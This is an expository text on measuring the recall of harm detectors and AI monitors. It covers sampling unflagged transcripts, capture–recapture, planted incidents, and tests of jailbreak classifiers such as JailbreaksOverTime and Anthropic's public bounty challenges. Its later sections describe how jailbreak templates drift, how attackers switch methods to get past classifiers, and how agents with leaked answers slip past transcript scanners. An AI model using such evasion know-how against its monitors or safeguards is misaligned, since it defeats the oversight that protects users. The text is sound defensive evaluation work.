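People have often mistaken the proactive rate for recall. In 2020 several news outlets reported that Facebook's systems caught about 95% of the hate speech on the site. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, made a similar mistake about terrorist propaganda in 2018. He told the Senate that AI had flagged 99% of the Islamic State and al-Qaeda content that Facebook took down, but the next day he told a House committee that Facebook's systems could take down 99% of such content on the site.

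Rosen, a Facebook vice president, acknowledged that the proactive rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing". He argued that deletions were also the wrong measure, because Facebook shows doubtful posts to fewer people when it isn't sure enough to remove them. He preferred prevalence, the share of all content views that are views of hate speech, which had fallen by almost half over nine months to about 0.05%. Prevalence includes views of posts that the systems missed, so it is a better guide to what users see. But it doesn't measure recall either, because it would also fall if people posted less hate speech.

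The internal estimates have weaknesses too. The public has only excerpts, which Haugen's side selected to contradict the company's statements, and they give few details of the method. But other internal documents in the same disclosure put the share of hate speech that Facebook acted on at about 2% and 3%, so the low figure doesn't depend on one memo. Even if the true share had been five times the highest estimate, Facebook would have removed only a quarter of the hate speech on its site.

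### Scoring incidents by how they came to light

A tester can limit these errors by noting how each incident was discovered, whether through a user's complaint, a routine audit or an automated alert. Incidents that the tested detector itself found should not count towards its score, and those found by a closely related detector are also suspect. For example, the list of four incidents from Anthropic's search partly reflects what Claude recognised as serious, and another monitor based on Claude may miss the same kinds of incident.

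Publishing a separate score for each kind of incident also helps. In the example with 1,000 incidents, the tester would report that the detector caught 90 of 100 conspicuous incidents and 8 of 40 quiet ones. The score for quiet incidents has a wide Wilson interval, about 10% to 35%, but it is far more informative than an overall score of 70%. Separate scores are accurate as long as the recorded incidents of each kind are typical of that kind. Combining them into a single recall figure requires estimating how many incidents of each kind happened, including unrecorded ones.

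Some kinds of incident may be missing from the record entirely, and adjusting the score cannot correct for that. The only remedy is to search a defined set of cases in full, including those that raised no alarm, as AISI did with its 122 runs.

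## Estimating how many incidents were missed

A company can't calculate recall without knowing how many incidents its detector missed. It can count the catches by checking the detector's flags, but to count the misses it has to search the inputs the detector let pass, nearly all of which are harmless. Several methods avoid reading all of them, but each relies on assumptions that can be badly wrong.

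Working with a detector's results gives people little idea of how much it misses. *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985) tested an IBM program that searched nearly 40,000 documents for the defence in a large corporate lawsuit. Two lawyers made 51 requests for information. For each one, paralegals kept refining the search until the lawyer stated in writing that it had found more than 75% of the relevant documents. The researchers then drew random samples from the documents the search had not found and gave them to the lawyers, who didn't know where they came from. For the 40 requests where the researchers estimated the share of relevant documents found, the average was only 20%.

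The lawyers had seen only what the search returned, and on average 79% of that was relevant. Many of the missing documents used words that nobody had thought to search for. Some documents about an accident, for instance, called it an "event" or a "difficulty", and the people who may have been to blame tended to use such euphemisms. The search may therefore have missed some of the most important evidence.

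The 20% is a maximum, because the researchers sampled only the parts of the collection they expected to be rich in relevant documents. Any relevant documents elsewhere would lower the figure. They sampled this way because fewer than 2% of the documents were relevant to most requests, so a random sample of the whole collection would have turned up very few. Even so, the study took eight people six months and cost almost half a million dollars.

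### Random samples of unflagged inputs

The most direct method is to read a random sample of the inputs that the detector didn't flag. Suppose a monitor flags 2,000 of 10 million transcripts, and reviewers confirm incidents in 400 of them. The reviewers then read 10,000 random unflagged transcripts and find no incidents.

If a share *p* of the unflagged transcripts contain incidents, the probability of finding none in a sample of *n* is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this probability falls to 5%. Taking logarithms of (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

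*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it also gives the upper bound on a detector's false alarm rate when the detector raises no false alarms.

Here the bound is 3/10,000, or 0.03%. Applied to 9,998,000 unflagged transcripts, that allows for about 3,000 missed incidents, so the monitor's recall could be as low as 400/3,400, or 12%. To support a claim of 90%, the company would have to show that the monitor missed no more than 44 incidents, because 400/444 is 90%. That would take a clean sample of about 675,000 transcripts:

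| Unflagged transcripts read, with no incidents | Reading time at 5 minutes each | Missed incidents, at most | Recall, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 830 hours | 3,000 | 12% |
| 100,000 | 8,300 hours | 300 | 57% |
| 675,000 | 56,000 hours | 44 | 90% |

The last row is about 28 years of full-time work for one person.

The 3,000 is an upper limit, not an estimate, since the true number could be zero. The same confusion can arise in drug safety, where regulators also use the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that basing a side effect's official frequency on the rule can make the effect look more common than it is.

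Finding one incident in the sample wouldn't narrow the estimate much either. The best estimate would then be about 1,000 missed incidents, but the 95% interval would run from roughly 25 to 5,600, so recall could be anywhere between 7% and 94%.

The calculation also assumes that the readers recognise every incident they see. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) calculated how many more transcripts reviewers must read if they miss some flaws. Their project looked for flaws in tests of AI agents, such as an agent having access to the answers. To rule out a flaw rate of 5%, a reviewer who notices every flaw must read 59 transcripts without finding one, while a reviewer who notices only half must read 119. If readers notice a share *s* of the incidents, the bound rises from 3/*n* to 3/(*sn*). With *s* = 80%, which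 Mohl and colleagues assumed for human reviewers, the limit in the example rises to 3,750 missed incidents and the lowest possible recall falls below 10%. Their AI scanners also found some flaws that the human reviewers would have struggled to identify without help, so 80% may be too high for subtle incidents.

Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, applied the rule of three to a real product, the mental-health chatbot Ash. They counted a failure whenever a user showed signs of suicidal thinking or self-harm and neither the chatbot nor a separate safety classifier offered crisis resources. An AI judge screened 20,000 conversations. Clinicians then checked the ones that the judge had flagged but the classifier had missed, and found 3 failures. Clinicians also reviewed 600 random conversations without knowing what the judge or the classifier had decided. They found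 no failures, which gives an upper bound of 0.5% on the failure rate.

That 0.5% bound allows for up to 100 failures in the 20,000 conversations, compared with the 3 known ones. It is also a percentage of all conversations, and only 6 of the 600 involved suicide or self-harm. The chatbot offered crisis resources in all 6, but with so few cases it could still fail in up to 46% of such conversations. The AI judge also flagged all 6, so its recall could be between 54% and 100%.

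Stamatis and colleagues used this range to estimate that the number of failures among the 20,000 was between 3 and about 5.5 (3 divided by 54%). The estimate assumes that the judge detects failures as often as it detects other conversations about suicide or self-harm. The judge, the classifier and the chatbot may well all miss a user who hints at suicide very indirectly, in which case the estimate is too low. The researchers, most of whom work for the company that makes Ash, acknowledge that 600 conversations are too few to reveal rare kinds of failure. Their sample also included only users who had agreed to share data for research.

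### Weighted samples and AI labels

When incidents are rare, a uniform random sample consists almost entirely of harmless inputs. A tester can find more incidents by sampling suspicious inputs more often and then correcting for this. If an incident had a chance π of entering the sample, it counts as 1/π incidents in the estimate:

missed incidents ≈ sum of 1/π over the incidents found in the sample.

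Suppose the monitor in the example gives each transcript a suspicion score, and 100,000 of the unflagged transcripts score just below the threshold. The reviewers read 5,000 of these and 5,000 of the other 9.9 million. Each transcript they read from the suspicious group represents 20, and each one from the rest represents 1,980. If they find 10 incidents in the suspicious group and none in the rest, they estimate that the monitor missed 10 × 20 = 200 incidents and that its recall is 400/(400 + 200), or 67%. A uniform sample of 10,000 would probably have contained none of those 200.

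However, the reviewers have now read only 5,000 transcripts from the much larger group. By the rule of three, that group could still contain about 5,900 incidents, and recall could be as low as 6%. Weighted sampling works well if most of the missed incidents scored just below the monitor's threshold, but it is worse than uniform sampling at ruling out incidents with very low scores.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind at Pinterest, the image-sharing site. Every day it estimates the share of views that go to rule-breaking posts, the same measure Facebook uses. The chance of sampling a post is roughly proportional to its views multiplied by a risk score from an existing model. In three policy areas, using the risk score increased the share of rule-breaking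 posts in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11. Pinterest's estimates correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports, which is further evidence that a record built from complaints can be a poor guide to what happened.

Pinterest gives every eligible post some chance of selection, even if its risk score is very low. Blair and Maron gave most documents no chance, so they could calculate only a maximum for recall. As long as every item has some chance of selection, a poor risk score makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. When Dobi and colleagues severely degraded the score in a simulation, the confidence interval became 63% wider, but the average estimate hardly changed.

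Favouring suspicious posts too strongly is also a mistake. In the same simulated population, sampling posts in proportion to their risk score made the interval 46% narrower than ignoring the score. Using the fourth power of the score instead made the interval almost three times as wide as using the score itself. The fourth-power sample contained plenty of violations, but its few low-scoring posts dominated the result because each represented so many others.

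A language model labels the sampled posts, which reduced Pinterest's cost per label by about 95%. But a small error rate in the labels can cause a large error in the estimate. If the true share of violations is *p*, and the labeller has recall *r* and false alarm rate *f*, then

measured share = *rp* + *f*(1 − *p*).

Suppose 1,000 of a million posts are violations, a prevalence of 0.1%. A labeller with 90% recall and a 0.1% false alarm rate would correctly label 900 violations and wrongly label 999 harmless posts as violations. About half of the measured violations would be false, and the measured prevalence would be 0.19%, almost double the true prevalence.

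The Rogan–Gladen correction solves the equation for *p*:

*p* = (measured share − *f*) / (*r* − *f*).

Here (0.19% − 0.1%) / (90% − 0.1%) gives the correct 0.1%. But the correction depends heavily on knowing *f*. If the company knew only that *f* was between 0.05% and 0.15%, the corrected prevalence could be anything from 0.04% to 0.16%. Knowing *f* even that precisely would require people to check about 15,000 harmless posts. So Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected figure, and applies the correction when false alarms become a noticeable part of it.

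When searching for missed incidents, it is often better to have people check everything the AI labels as an incident. This removes the false alarms, so only the AI's recall still matters. Suppose an AI with a recall of 50% and a false alarm rate of 0.1% reads 1.35 million random unflagged transcripts. People would need to check about 1,350 of them, which takes roughly 110 hours instead of 56,000. If none of those were real incidents, the company could claim that its monitor's recall is at least 90%.

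That claim depends on the 50% being accurate, and the 50% is itself a recall figure that is just as hard to measure. In the tests by Mohl and colleagues, the recall of individual AI scanners ranged from 17% to 93%, depending on the model and the kind of flaw. The AI reader will probably do worse than usual on incidents the monitor missed, especially if both use similar models. If its recall on those incidents were 10%, the same clean result would support a recall of only 64% for the monitor.

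Pinterest has people check a random part of its daily sample, including posts that the labeller passed, to estimate the labeller's error rates. This is the right way to measure *r*, but it needs a reasonable number of real violations. If only a few transcripts in millions contained incidents, the people checking would hardly ever see one.

### Comparing two lists

Ecologists use a method called capture–recapture to estimate the size of animal populations they can't count directly. For example, they catch some fish in a lake, tag and release them, then later catch a second group and count the tags. If a tenth of the second catch has tags, the first catch was probably about a tenth of the fish in the lake. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) notes that researchers have also used this method to estimate how many faults a large codebase contains.

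For a detector, the first list contains the *n*₁ real incidents it caught, and the second contains the *n*₂ incidents in the company's record. Let *m* be the number on both lists and *N* the unknown total. If the lists are independent, meaning that an incident's presence on one doesn't affect its chance of being on the other, the detector should have caught about the same share of the recorded incidents as of all incidents:

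*m* / *n*₂ = *n*₁ / *N*, so *N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*.

This takes little work, because the company already has both lists. But it gives no new information about recall. Recall is *n*₁/*N*, and substituting the formula for *N* gives *m*/*n*₂, which is retrospective recall, the share of recorded incidents that the detector caught. Epidemiologists do the same calculation when they divide the number of reported cases by a capture–recapture estimate of the total. *The Czech Surveillance System for Invasive Pneumococcal Disease, 2008-2013* does this to measure how completely doctors report a disease. A company that treats retrospective recall as recall is therefore assuming that its two lists are independent, even if it doesn't use capture–recapture.

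In the earlier example with 200 conspicuous and 800 quiet incidents, the lists are not independent, because both the detector and the people keeping the record tend to miss the quiet ones:

| | Conspicuous | Quiet | Both kinds together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught by the detector (*n*₁) | 180 | 160 | 340 |
| Recorded (*n*₂) | 100 | 40 | 140 |
| On both lists (*m*) | 90 | 8 | 98 |
| Estimated total | 200 | 800 | 486 |
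| True total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

For both kinds together, the formula gives 340 × 140 / 98, or about 486 incidents, less than half the true number. Shared blind spots make the lists overlap more than independent lists would. A large overlap looks like evidence that few incidents are missing from both, so the estimate is too low.

The separate estimates for the two kinds are correct because, in this example, the detector and the record are independent within each kind. *Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* likewise makes separate estimates for different groups when its two sources cover them unequally. To estimate separately, a tester has to know which differences matter and have enough cases of each kind. Only 8 quiet incidents were both found by the detector and listed in the record. If chance had made that number 5, the estimate would have been 1,280 instead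 of 800.

The method can also overestimate the total. A jailbreak classifier that blocks an attack prevents the harm that somebody would have reported, so the attacks it catches rarely appear in a record of complaints. The two lists then hardly overlap, and the estimate is far too high. Poor matching also raises the estimate. If the company failed to recognise 20 of the 98 shared incidents as the same events, its estimate would rise from 486 to 610.

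Sometimes an incident is on one list because it was on the other, for instance when an engineer writes a report after reading the monitor's flag. *Recapture or Precapture?* (Jones, Hickman and colleagues, 2014) calls such cases "precaptured" and shows that they can seriously bias the estimate. *Improving estimates of pertussis burden in Ontario, Canada 2010–2017*, a study of whooping cough, combined closely related sources into one list before comparing it with others. A company could likewise combine its monitor's flags with the reports they prompted, but it would then need another list that doesn't depend on either.

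Additional lists help only partly. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends using at least three, which lets researchers estimate how strongly the lists in each pair depend on each other. They must still assume that there is no further dependence among all three, and Jones and colleagues found that referrals between lists often break that assumption. Incidents that leave no trace will be missing from every list, however many there are.

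When a company has good reason to think that both lists favour conspicuous incidents, it can report the result as a limit, which is more useful than an exact figure that is wrong. In the example, it could say that there were at least about 486 incidents and that the detector's recall was at most about 70%.

### Planted cases

A company can also plant known incidents in live traffic and measure recall directly as the share its monitor flags. If the monitor catches 90 of 100 planted incidents, the Wilson interval for recall is 83% to 94%. Planting 100 incidents takes far less work than reading hundreds of thousands of transcripts, but the result applies to real incidents only if the planted ones are equally hard to detect.

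Airports have long tested their security staff this way. Software projects an image of a gun, knife or bomb onto the X-ray image of a real bag and records whether the screener notices it. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger asked 51 professional screeners to rate a sample of 600 such images from an airport where screeners caught 88% of the planted threats. After correcting for the number of missed threats in the sample, they found that 34% of the images contained visible errors or an unrealistic scenario. In some, the threat seemed to pass through another object. In others, a gun lay on top of a small purse, where a terrorist would be unlikely to hide it.

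These flaws probably don't explain most of the 88%. Even if screeners had caught every unrealistic image, they would still have caught about 82% of the realistic ones. But planting also changes how people work, because screeners miss more threats when threats are very rare, and planted images make threats seem more common. Reviewers who regularly see planted incidents among a monitor's flags may likewise become more alert, so they could perform better during the test than they would without it.

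Planted software bugs have proved much easier to find than real ones. In *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2022) ran eight fuzzers, which are tools that feed a program huge numbers of altered inputs to make it crash. Together, the fuzzers found 828 of 978 planted bugs in 16 test programs. They found none of the 50 real, publicly documented bugs in the same collection, although the experiments used more than 80 years of processor time. The planted bugs tended to lie on the main path through the program, where the fuzzers quickly reached them, while the real ones were in code that runs less often. A developer who judged the fuzzers by the planted bugs alone would have expected them to find most real bugs too.

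Planted cases of AI misbehaviour can have a similar problem. Mohl and colleagues gave some agents the correct answers to test whether their scanners would detect it. When the agents were also told to reveal that they had the answers, for instance by saying so, the scanners almost always flagged the transcript, but real agents would rarely be so obvious. Without that instruction, the agents often ignored the answers and did the task honestly, sometimes failing it. If a scanner didn't flag such a transcript, this might be counted as a miss, even though there was little or nothing to find.

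Planted cases can be harder than real incidents too, especially if an expert designs them to evade the monitor. A team can check for differences in difficulty by mixing planted cases with real incidents and asking people who know the field to tell them apart. If these people can't, the planted cases are at least superficially realistic. The mix of planted cases could still differ from the mix of real incidents, because the team can plant only the kinds of incident it has thought of.

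Even unrepresentative planted cases can show whether the whole process works. If a planted transcript never reaches a reviewer because of a broken connection, the team has found a fault that would also affect real incidents. Planted cases can also test the people who read random samples. If the team hides 50 known incidents among the 10,000 unflagged transcripts and the readers notice only 30, their recall is about 60%, and the 95% limit on missed incidents rises from 3,000 to about 5,000.

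### Reading a small set in full

The most reliable method is to read a limited set of inputs in full, as AISI nearly did with its 122 runs. The reviewers then know nearly every incident in the set and can calculate the detector's recall directly. They can also use the set to measure an AI labeller's error rates and check whether planted cases look like real ones.

A full review can still miss incidents, and two people can estimate how many by reading the same material independently and comparing what they find. Suppose one finds 20 incidents, the other finds 18, and 15 are on both lists, so together they have found 23. The capture–recapture formula estimates the total as 20 × 18 / 15 = 24, which means they missed about one. The real total is probably higher, because both readers are likely to overlook the subtlest cases.

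A small set is useful only if it contains enough incidents. If one transcript in 20,000 contains an incident, reading 2,000 random transcripts will usually reveal none. A company can choose a set where incidents are more common, such as tests that give agents unusual freedom, but the detector's recall there may differ from its recall in ordinary use. Such a set may still contain few incidents. If a monitor had flagged all 10 of the AISI runs with unsanctioned actions, that would have shown only that its recall was at least 74%, even if those runs had been independent.

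## Testing jailbreak detectors on past jailbreaks

Jailbreaks are easier to collect than most incidents, because the people who find them often publish them. A developer can run a classifier on thousands of old jailbreaks in an afternoon. But attackers change methods that a classifier blocks, so a high score on old jailbreaks can quickly stop showing how well the classifier catches current ones.

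### The JailbreaksOverTime experiment

In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) sorted 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts by date, from February to December 2023. They trained a small language model on the first month of data to tell the two apart. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

They compared this fixed detector with one that they retrained every week. The retrained detector used its own classifications of the past week's prompts as labels, so nobody had to label anything after the first month. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the fixed detector missed about 4% of the jailbreaks and the retrained one missed 0.3%. Retraining with correct labels did no better.

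The data are now three years old, so these miss rates are weak evidence about current attacks. They are also based on fewer cases than it seems. Piet and colleagues averaged the miss rate over 28-day windows, which contain about 360 jailbreaks each, so 5.5% is roughly 20 missed prompts. About 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks came from only 76 templates, an average of about 40 prompts per template, so one or two newly popular templates could account for all 20 misses. The researchers repeated their main experiments ten times with different random seeds, but that doesn't show how much the results would change with other templates.

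### How the archive was made

The 76 templates came from JailbreakChat, a public website where people posted jailbreaks and voted on them. Piet and colleagues recovered the votes from 188 archived copies of the site, then drew ten prompts for each day. About half the time, they chose a template with probability proportional to its net votes, to imitate novices who copy a well-known jailbreak. The rest of the time, the probability was proportional to how fast the template's votes were rising, to imitate experienced users who follow trends. They inserted a different harmful request into the template each time, so the detector couldn't succeed by memorising requests.

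These 3,000 prompts therefore simulate what attackers might have sent. Another 900 came from an existing collection of posts on forums such as Reddit and Discord. The researchers started with 3,219 posts labelled as jailbreaks and rejected most of them, often because they were duplicates or worked for only one request. The harmless prompts came from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations.

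Several kinds of attempt are missing or mislabelled:

| Gap in the archive | Likely effect on the detector's score |
|---|---|
| Attacks spread over several messages | Recall too high, especially for a detector that reads one message at a time |
| Jailbreaks written for one particular request | Recall probably too high, because these vary more and attackers rarely reuse them |
| Jailbreaks that people kept private | Recall probably too high, because developers can't train on them |
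| Attackers who know about the detector and try to evade it | Recall too high |
| Uses of a template before its votes peaked | Unclear, because early examples are unfamiliar but could also help retraining |
| Jailbreaks still labelled as harmless | False alarm rate too high, because a correct flag counts as a mistake |

Most of these gaps make the covariance in the selective-recording formula positive, because the attempts that reach a public website are also the ones a detector is likely to catch. The most important gap is probably the researchers' assumption that attackers were unaware of the detector. It had never blocked anyone in the archive, so none of them had a reason to work around it.

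The last row of the table comes from how they cleaned the harmless prompts. They gave each prompt to a language model, read the 1,200 or so prompts whose responses were flagged as harmful, and found 54 hidden jailbreaks. Any jailbreaks that the model refused may still be in the harmless set.

### Splitting by date and by family

Prompts that share a template are near-copies, so splitting a log at random makes the test too easy. A common choice is to train on 80% of the prompts and test on the other 20%. If three prompts share a template and one is in the test set, the chance that the other two are also there is about 0.2², or 4%, so the detector has trained on at least one of them about 96% of the time. If 40 prompts share a template, the detector has almost certainly trained on at least one.

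Suppose a detector catches 99% of prompts from templates it has seen and 50% of the rest. With invented shares of familiar templates, its score depends heavily on the split:

| How the developer splits the log | Test prompts with a familiar template | Score |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 95% | 97% |
| By date, training on older prompts | 70% | 84% |
| By family, leaving whole families out of training | 0% | 50% |

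The random split estimates how well the detector would do on more prompts from the same log. The date split estimates how well it would do next month, on a mix of old and new attacks, which is closer to what a developer usually wants to know. The family split estimates how well it would do on a kind of attack absent from its training data. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) adds that data collected at a single moment can't show change over time, however the tester splits it.

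Splitting the data by date can still make the test too easy if every attack family appears in both the training and test data. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) shows this with detectors of attacks on computer networks. With a random split, three detectors caught at least 99.9% of attacks from known families. When the researchers trained them on the earliest 70% of each family and tested them on the latest 30%, they still caught between 96% and 99.8%. When the researchers used random splits but left one family at a time out of training, the three detectors caught an average of only 76%, 40% and 26% of attacks from the missing family.

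For malicious prompts, the best evidence comes from *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026), the source of the 8.4-point gap that Neves and colleagues cite. Fomin trained classifiers on 18 collections of malicious and harmless prompts. When Fomin split the prompts randomly into training and test sets, the main classifier had an AUC of 0.996, meaning it ranked a malicious prompt below a harmless one in only 0.4% of pairs. When Fomin instead held out one whole collection at a time for testing, AUC fell to 0.912 and the share of misranked pairs rose to 8.8%. Across classifiers built on four language models, AUC fell by 8 to 16.5 points.

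One possible reason is that a classifier can learn to recognise a prompt's source. A separate classifier identified the right collection about 97% of the time, and many collections were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a prompt's source often revealed its label. This can't be the whole explanation, because the gap was also large on collections that contained both kinds of prompt. JailbreaksOverTime could have the same problem, since nearly all its jailbreaks came from jailbreak websites and forums, while its harmless prompts came from WildChat. Splitting it by date doesn't help, because the jailbreaks and harmless prompts come from different sources in every month.

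A developer can check for such shortcuts by testing a rule that is obviously too simple. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026), a study of attacks on AI agents, describes an early version of its test set. The malicious texts had a median of about 20 words and the harmless ones about 120, so a classifier could get nearly everything right from length alone. The researchers replaced that version and kept each attack and its near-duplicate on the same side of the split.

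Reports should also give a separate score for each family of jailbreaks, at a stated false alarm rate. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested four detectors on 12 families and found that a detector sometimes had a high AUC for a family but low recall at the threshold in use. Adding examples of one family to a detector's reference data could make it worse at catching others, so developers have to retest every family after updating a detector. In one published family, all the prompts contained the same harmful request, so the researchers had to build 850 new prompts with different requests to test it properly.

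They also found that a threshold chosen on curated test prompts may not work on real traffic. One detector, set to flag 5% of a curated set of harmless prompts, flagged between 12% and 27% of real users' harmless prompts, depending on the language model it was attached to. JailbreaksOverTime does better here because its harmless prompts are real conversations.

### Old jailbreaks and newer defences

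People wrote the jailbreaks in an archive to beat the defences of the time, so these jailbreaks tend to get easier to stop. 0DIN, a company that pays people for finding jailbreaks, runs its catalogue of known ones on each new model. Hall (2026) reports in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* that 130 of them worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Claude Fable 5. The Fable 5 test ended early when Anthropic suspended access to the model, so 11 is a minimum. Hall doesn't give the size of the catalogue, and 0DIN sells a scanner based on such tests. But *JailMeter* (2026) tested 11 published methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and also found lower success rates on the newer ones.

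A fall in the success rate of published jailbreaks doesn't show how well a model would resist new ones, because its developer may have trained it to refuse those specific jailbreaks.

A jailbreak that succeeded once can fail when a small detail changes. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) started with 786 prompts that had worked on a small Llama model when its instructions gave a particular date. When the researchers changed only that date, up to 32% of the successes they had reproduced failed. An archive of successful jailbreaks should therefore record the exact model and settings. Otherwise, a tester may later rerun a prompt that fails harmlessly and count it as a miss when the detector doesn't flag it.

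### When attackers change methods

An attacker who is blocked will usually try something else, and this can ruin a detector's recall even if nobody invents a new method. Suppose attackers use ten methods equally often, and a detector catches 99% of attempts with nine of them but only 10% with the tenth. Its recall on the log is

0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 10% ≈ 90%.

If half the attempts with the nine blocked methods now switch to the tenth, that method accounts for 55% of all attempts. Recall becomes

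0.45 × 99% + 0.55 × 10% ≈ 50%.

The detector still catches each method exactly as well as before. Splitting the old log by date or family wouldn't have predicted the fall, because the fall happens only after attackers encounter the detector. Fomin likewise warns that a classifier can do well on unfamiliar collections and still fail against someone trying to evade it, and cites research where adaptive attacks got past twelve recent defences.

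The main evidence on the other side comes from Piet and colleagues, who found that general-purpose jailbreaks changed slowly enough for a detector to keep up by learning from its own verdicts. This was true even though AI companies were already training their models to resist known jailbreaks in 2023, which gave attackers a reason to change their methods. If jailbreaks still change this slowly, a developer shouldn't expect old scores to stay accurate, but can expect regular retraining to limit the detector's decline.

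Retraining worked only under certain conditions, though. When the detector started with one week of labelled data instead of a month, its recall at a 1% false alarm rate was 97.5% with weekly retraining on its own verdicts and 98.0% without retraining. When it also retrained only every two months, it did no better than the fixed detector at a stricter threshold, whereas retraining with correct labels still raised recall to 99.6%. This is probably because the detector labels every jailbreak it misses as harmless and then trains on that mistake. If it misses nearly all examples of a new family, retraining can make the problem worse.

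The researchers also tried two families of computer-generated attacks that were not in the archive. The retrained detector caught only 9% of the prompts in one family and 12% in the other. Another detector they had built caught 40% and 59% of the same prompts. It checks whether a suspicious prompt also gets a model to answer other harmful requests, so the prompt doesn't have to resemble known jailbreaks. But on the archive, it caught only 81.5% of jailbreaks at a 1% false alarm rate, compared with 99.8% for the retrained detector. A developer who chose between them using the archive alone would have picked the one much worse at catching these new attacks.

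A more recent test suggests that new attacks now arrive faster. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) follows a classifier that the Chinese security company Sangfor deployed on 30 March 2026. By June, the company had found 15 new kinds of threat that required an update. The researchers studied six of these, including three new jailbreak techniques. The original classifier had F1 scores of 0.73, 0.84 and 0.58 on those three techniques. Its scores on six older public benchmarks ranged from 0.77 to 0.94, so those benchmarks did little to predict its weakest results.

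The classifier also had a different kind of failure that the score of 0.84 doesn't show. It caught 97% of the malicious prompts that used this technique, but it also flagged 67% of the harmless prompts in that test. Testing it only on jailbreaks would have missed these false positives and made it look excellent.

Sangfor's automated system usually retrained the classifier within 16 to 24 hours and dealt with 14 of the 15 threats. On the three jailbreak techniques, the final version scored at least 0.96 on prompts from the company's traffic and at least 0.92 on versions reproduced from published research, which it had not trained on. This supports the view that retraining can keep up with new threats, but Sangfor's system relied on people to confirm each one first, which the detector in JailbreaksOverTime did not. The six threats were also ones the classifier had already missed, so its low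 scores on them overstate how much it had declined on attacks in general. Several of the researchers work for Sangfor.

If a detector will be updated in use, a fair replay should include the updates. The tester goes through the log in chronological order, retraining the detector at each point only on what the developer would have known by then and scoring it on the following week. If people will confirm new threats in real use, the replay also has to allow for the time that confirmation takes.

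### Public challenges as forward tests

A developer can invite people to attack a frozen jailbreak detector and get thousands of new attempts within days, whereas testing a detector on future outages requires waiting for them to happen.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a public challenge that Anthropic ran in February 2025. Participants tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons from a version of Claude guarded by classifiers, which Anthropic left unchanged throughout. The 339 participants had more than 300,000 chat interactions and spent about 3,700 hours in total. Nobody succeeded on all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One of them used what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that worked on every question.

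Earlier results had looked better. In an automated test on 10,000 computer-generated jailbreaks, which included many of the most effective known attacks, only 4.4% succeeded, compared with 86% without the classifiers. But an attacker can try many times. If each attempt had an independent 4.4% chance of success, 50 attempts would give about a 90% chance of at least one success. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the accompanying paper, also reports that an earlier bounty programme found no universal jailbreak in an estimated 4,720 hours. That programme used a prototype that refused too many harmless requests to be practical. The estimate has a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417 hours and may be too high, because it depends partly on what participants reported.

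The result of the challenge depends on what counts as an incident. All 339 participants passed the first level, so the classifiers failed hundreds of times if one detailed answer counts, but only once if the jailbreak has to be universal. The challenge was easier than a real attack in some ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to try the instructions out. In a real attack, Anthropic could also investigate users who repeatedly set off the classifiers. But a real attacker may have much longer than a week.

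A jailbreaking challenge doesn't measure a detector's recall, because thousands of attempts by a few hundred people are not a random sample of attacks. Anthropic reports that testers of its next system, released in January 2026, found one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. But anyone who finds a vulnerability can use it repeatedly, so a low rate per attempt gives little reassurance, and the number of hours people needed to find it is more useful.

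Even measured in hours, the evidence is thinner than the number of attempts suggests. Testers spent 1,700 hours on the newer system and found no universal jailbreak. If people found them at the rate of the 2025 challenge, one in 3,700 hours, the chance of finding none in 1,700 hours would still be

e^(−1,700/3,700) ≈ 63%.

By the rule of three, the result is compatible with a rate as high as one universal jailbreak about every 570 hours. These figures count all hours equally, although an expert's hour is worth far more than a beginner's. The newer system may well be better, but this comparison can't show it. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the paper on the newer system, testers reported their own development time, and an answer counted as a success if it scored at least half as well as one from an unguarded model.

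Anthropic ran another public bounty before it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. SC Media reports that participants made about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours and found two jailbreaks that worked only for particular tasks, but no universal one. 0DIN then found 11 jailbreaks in its existing catalogue that worked on the first day. The two counts don't necessarily conflict, because the tests may have used different targets and definitions of success. SecurityWeek reported that, soon after the release, a well-known jailbreaker also claimed to have bypassed the model's safeguards, and that Anthropic replied that the resulting answers offered no meaningful help with real-world harm. Whether this incident belongs in the record depends on whether a jailbreak must produce something dangerous or only something the model should have refused.

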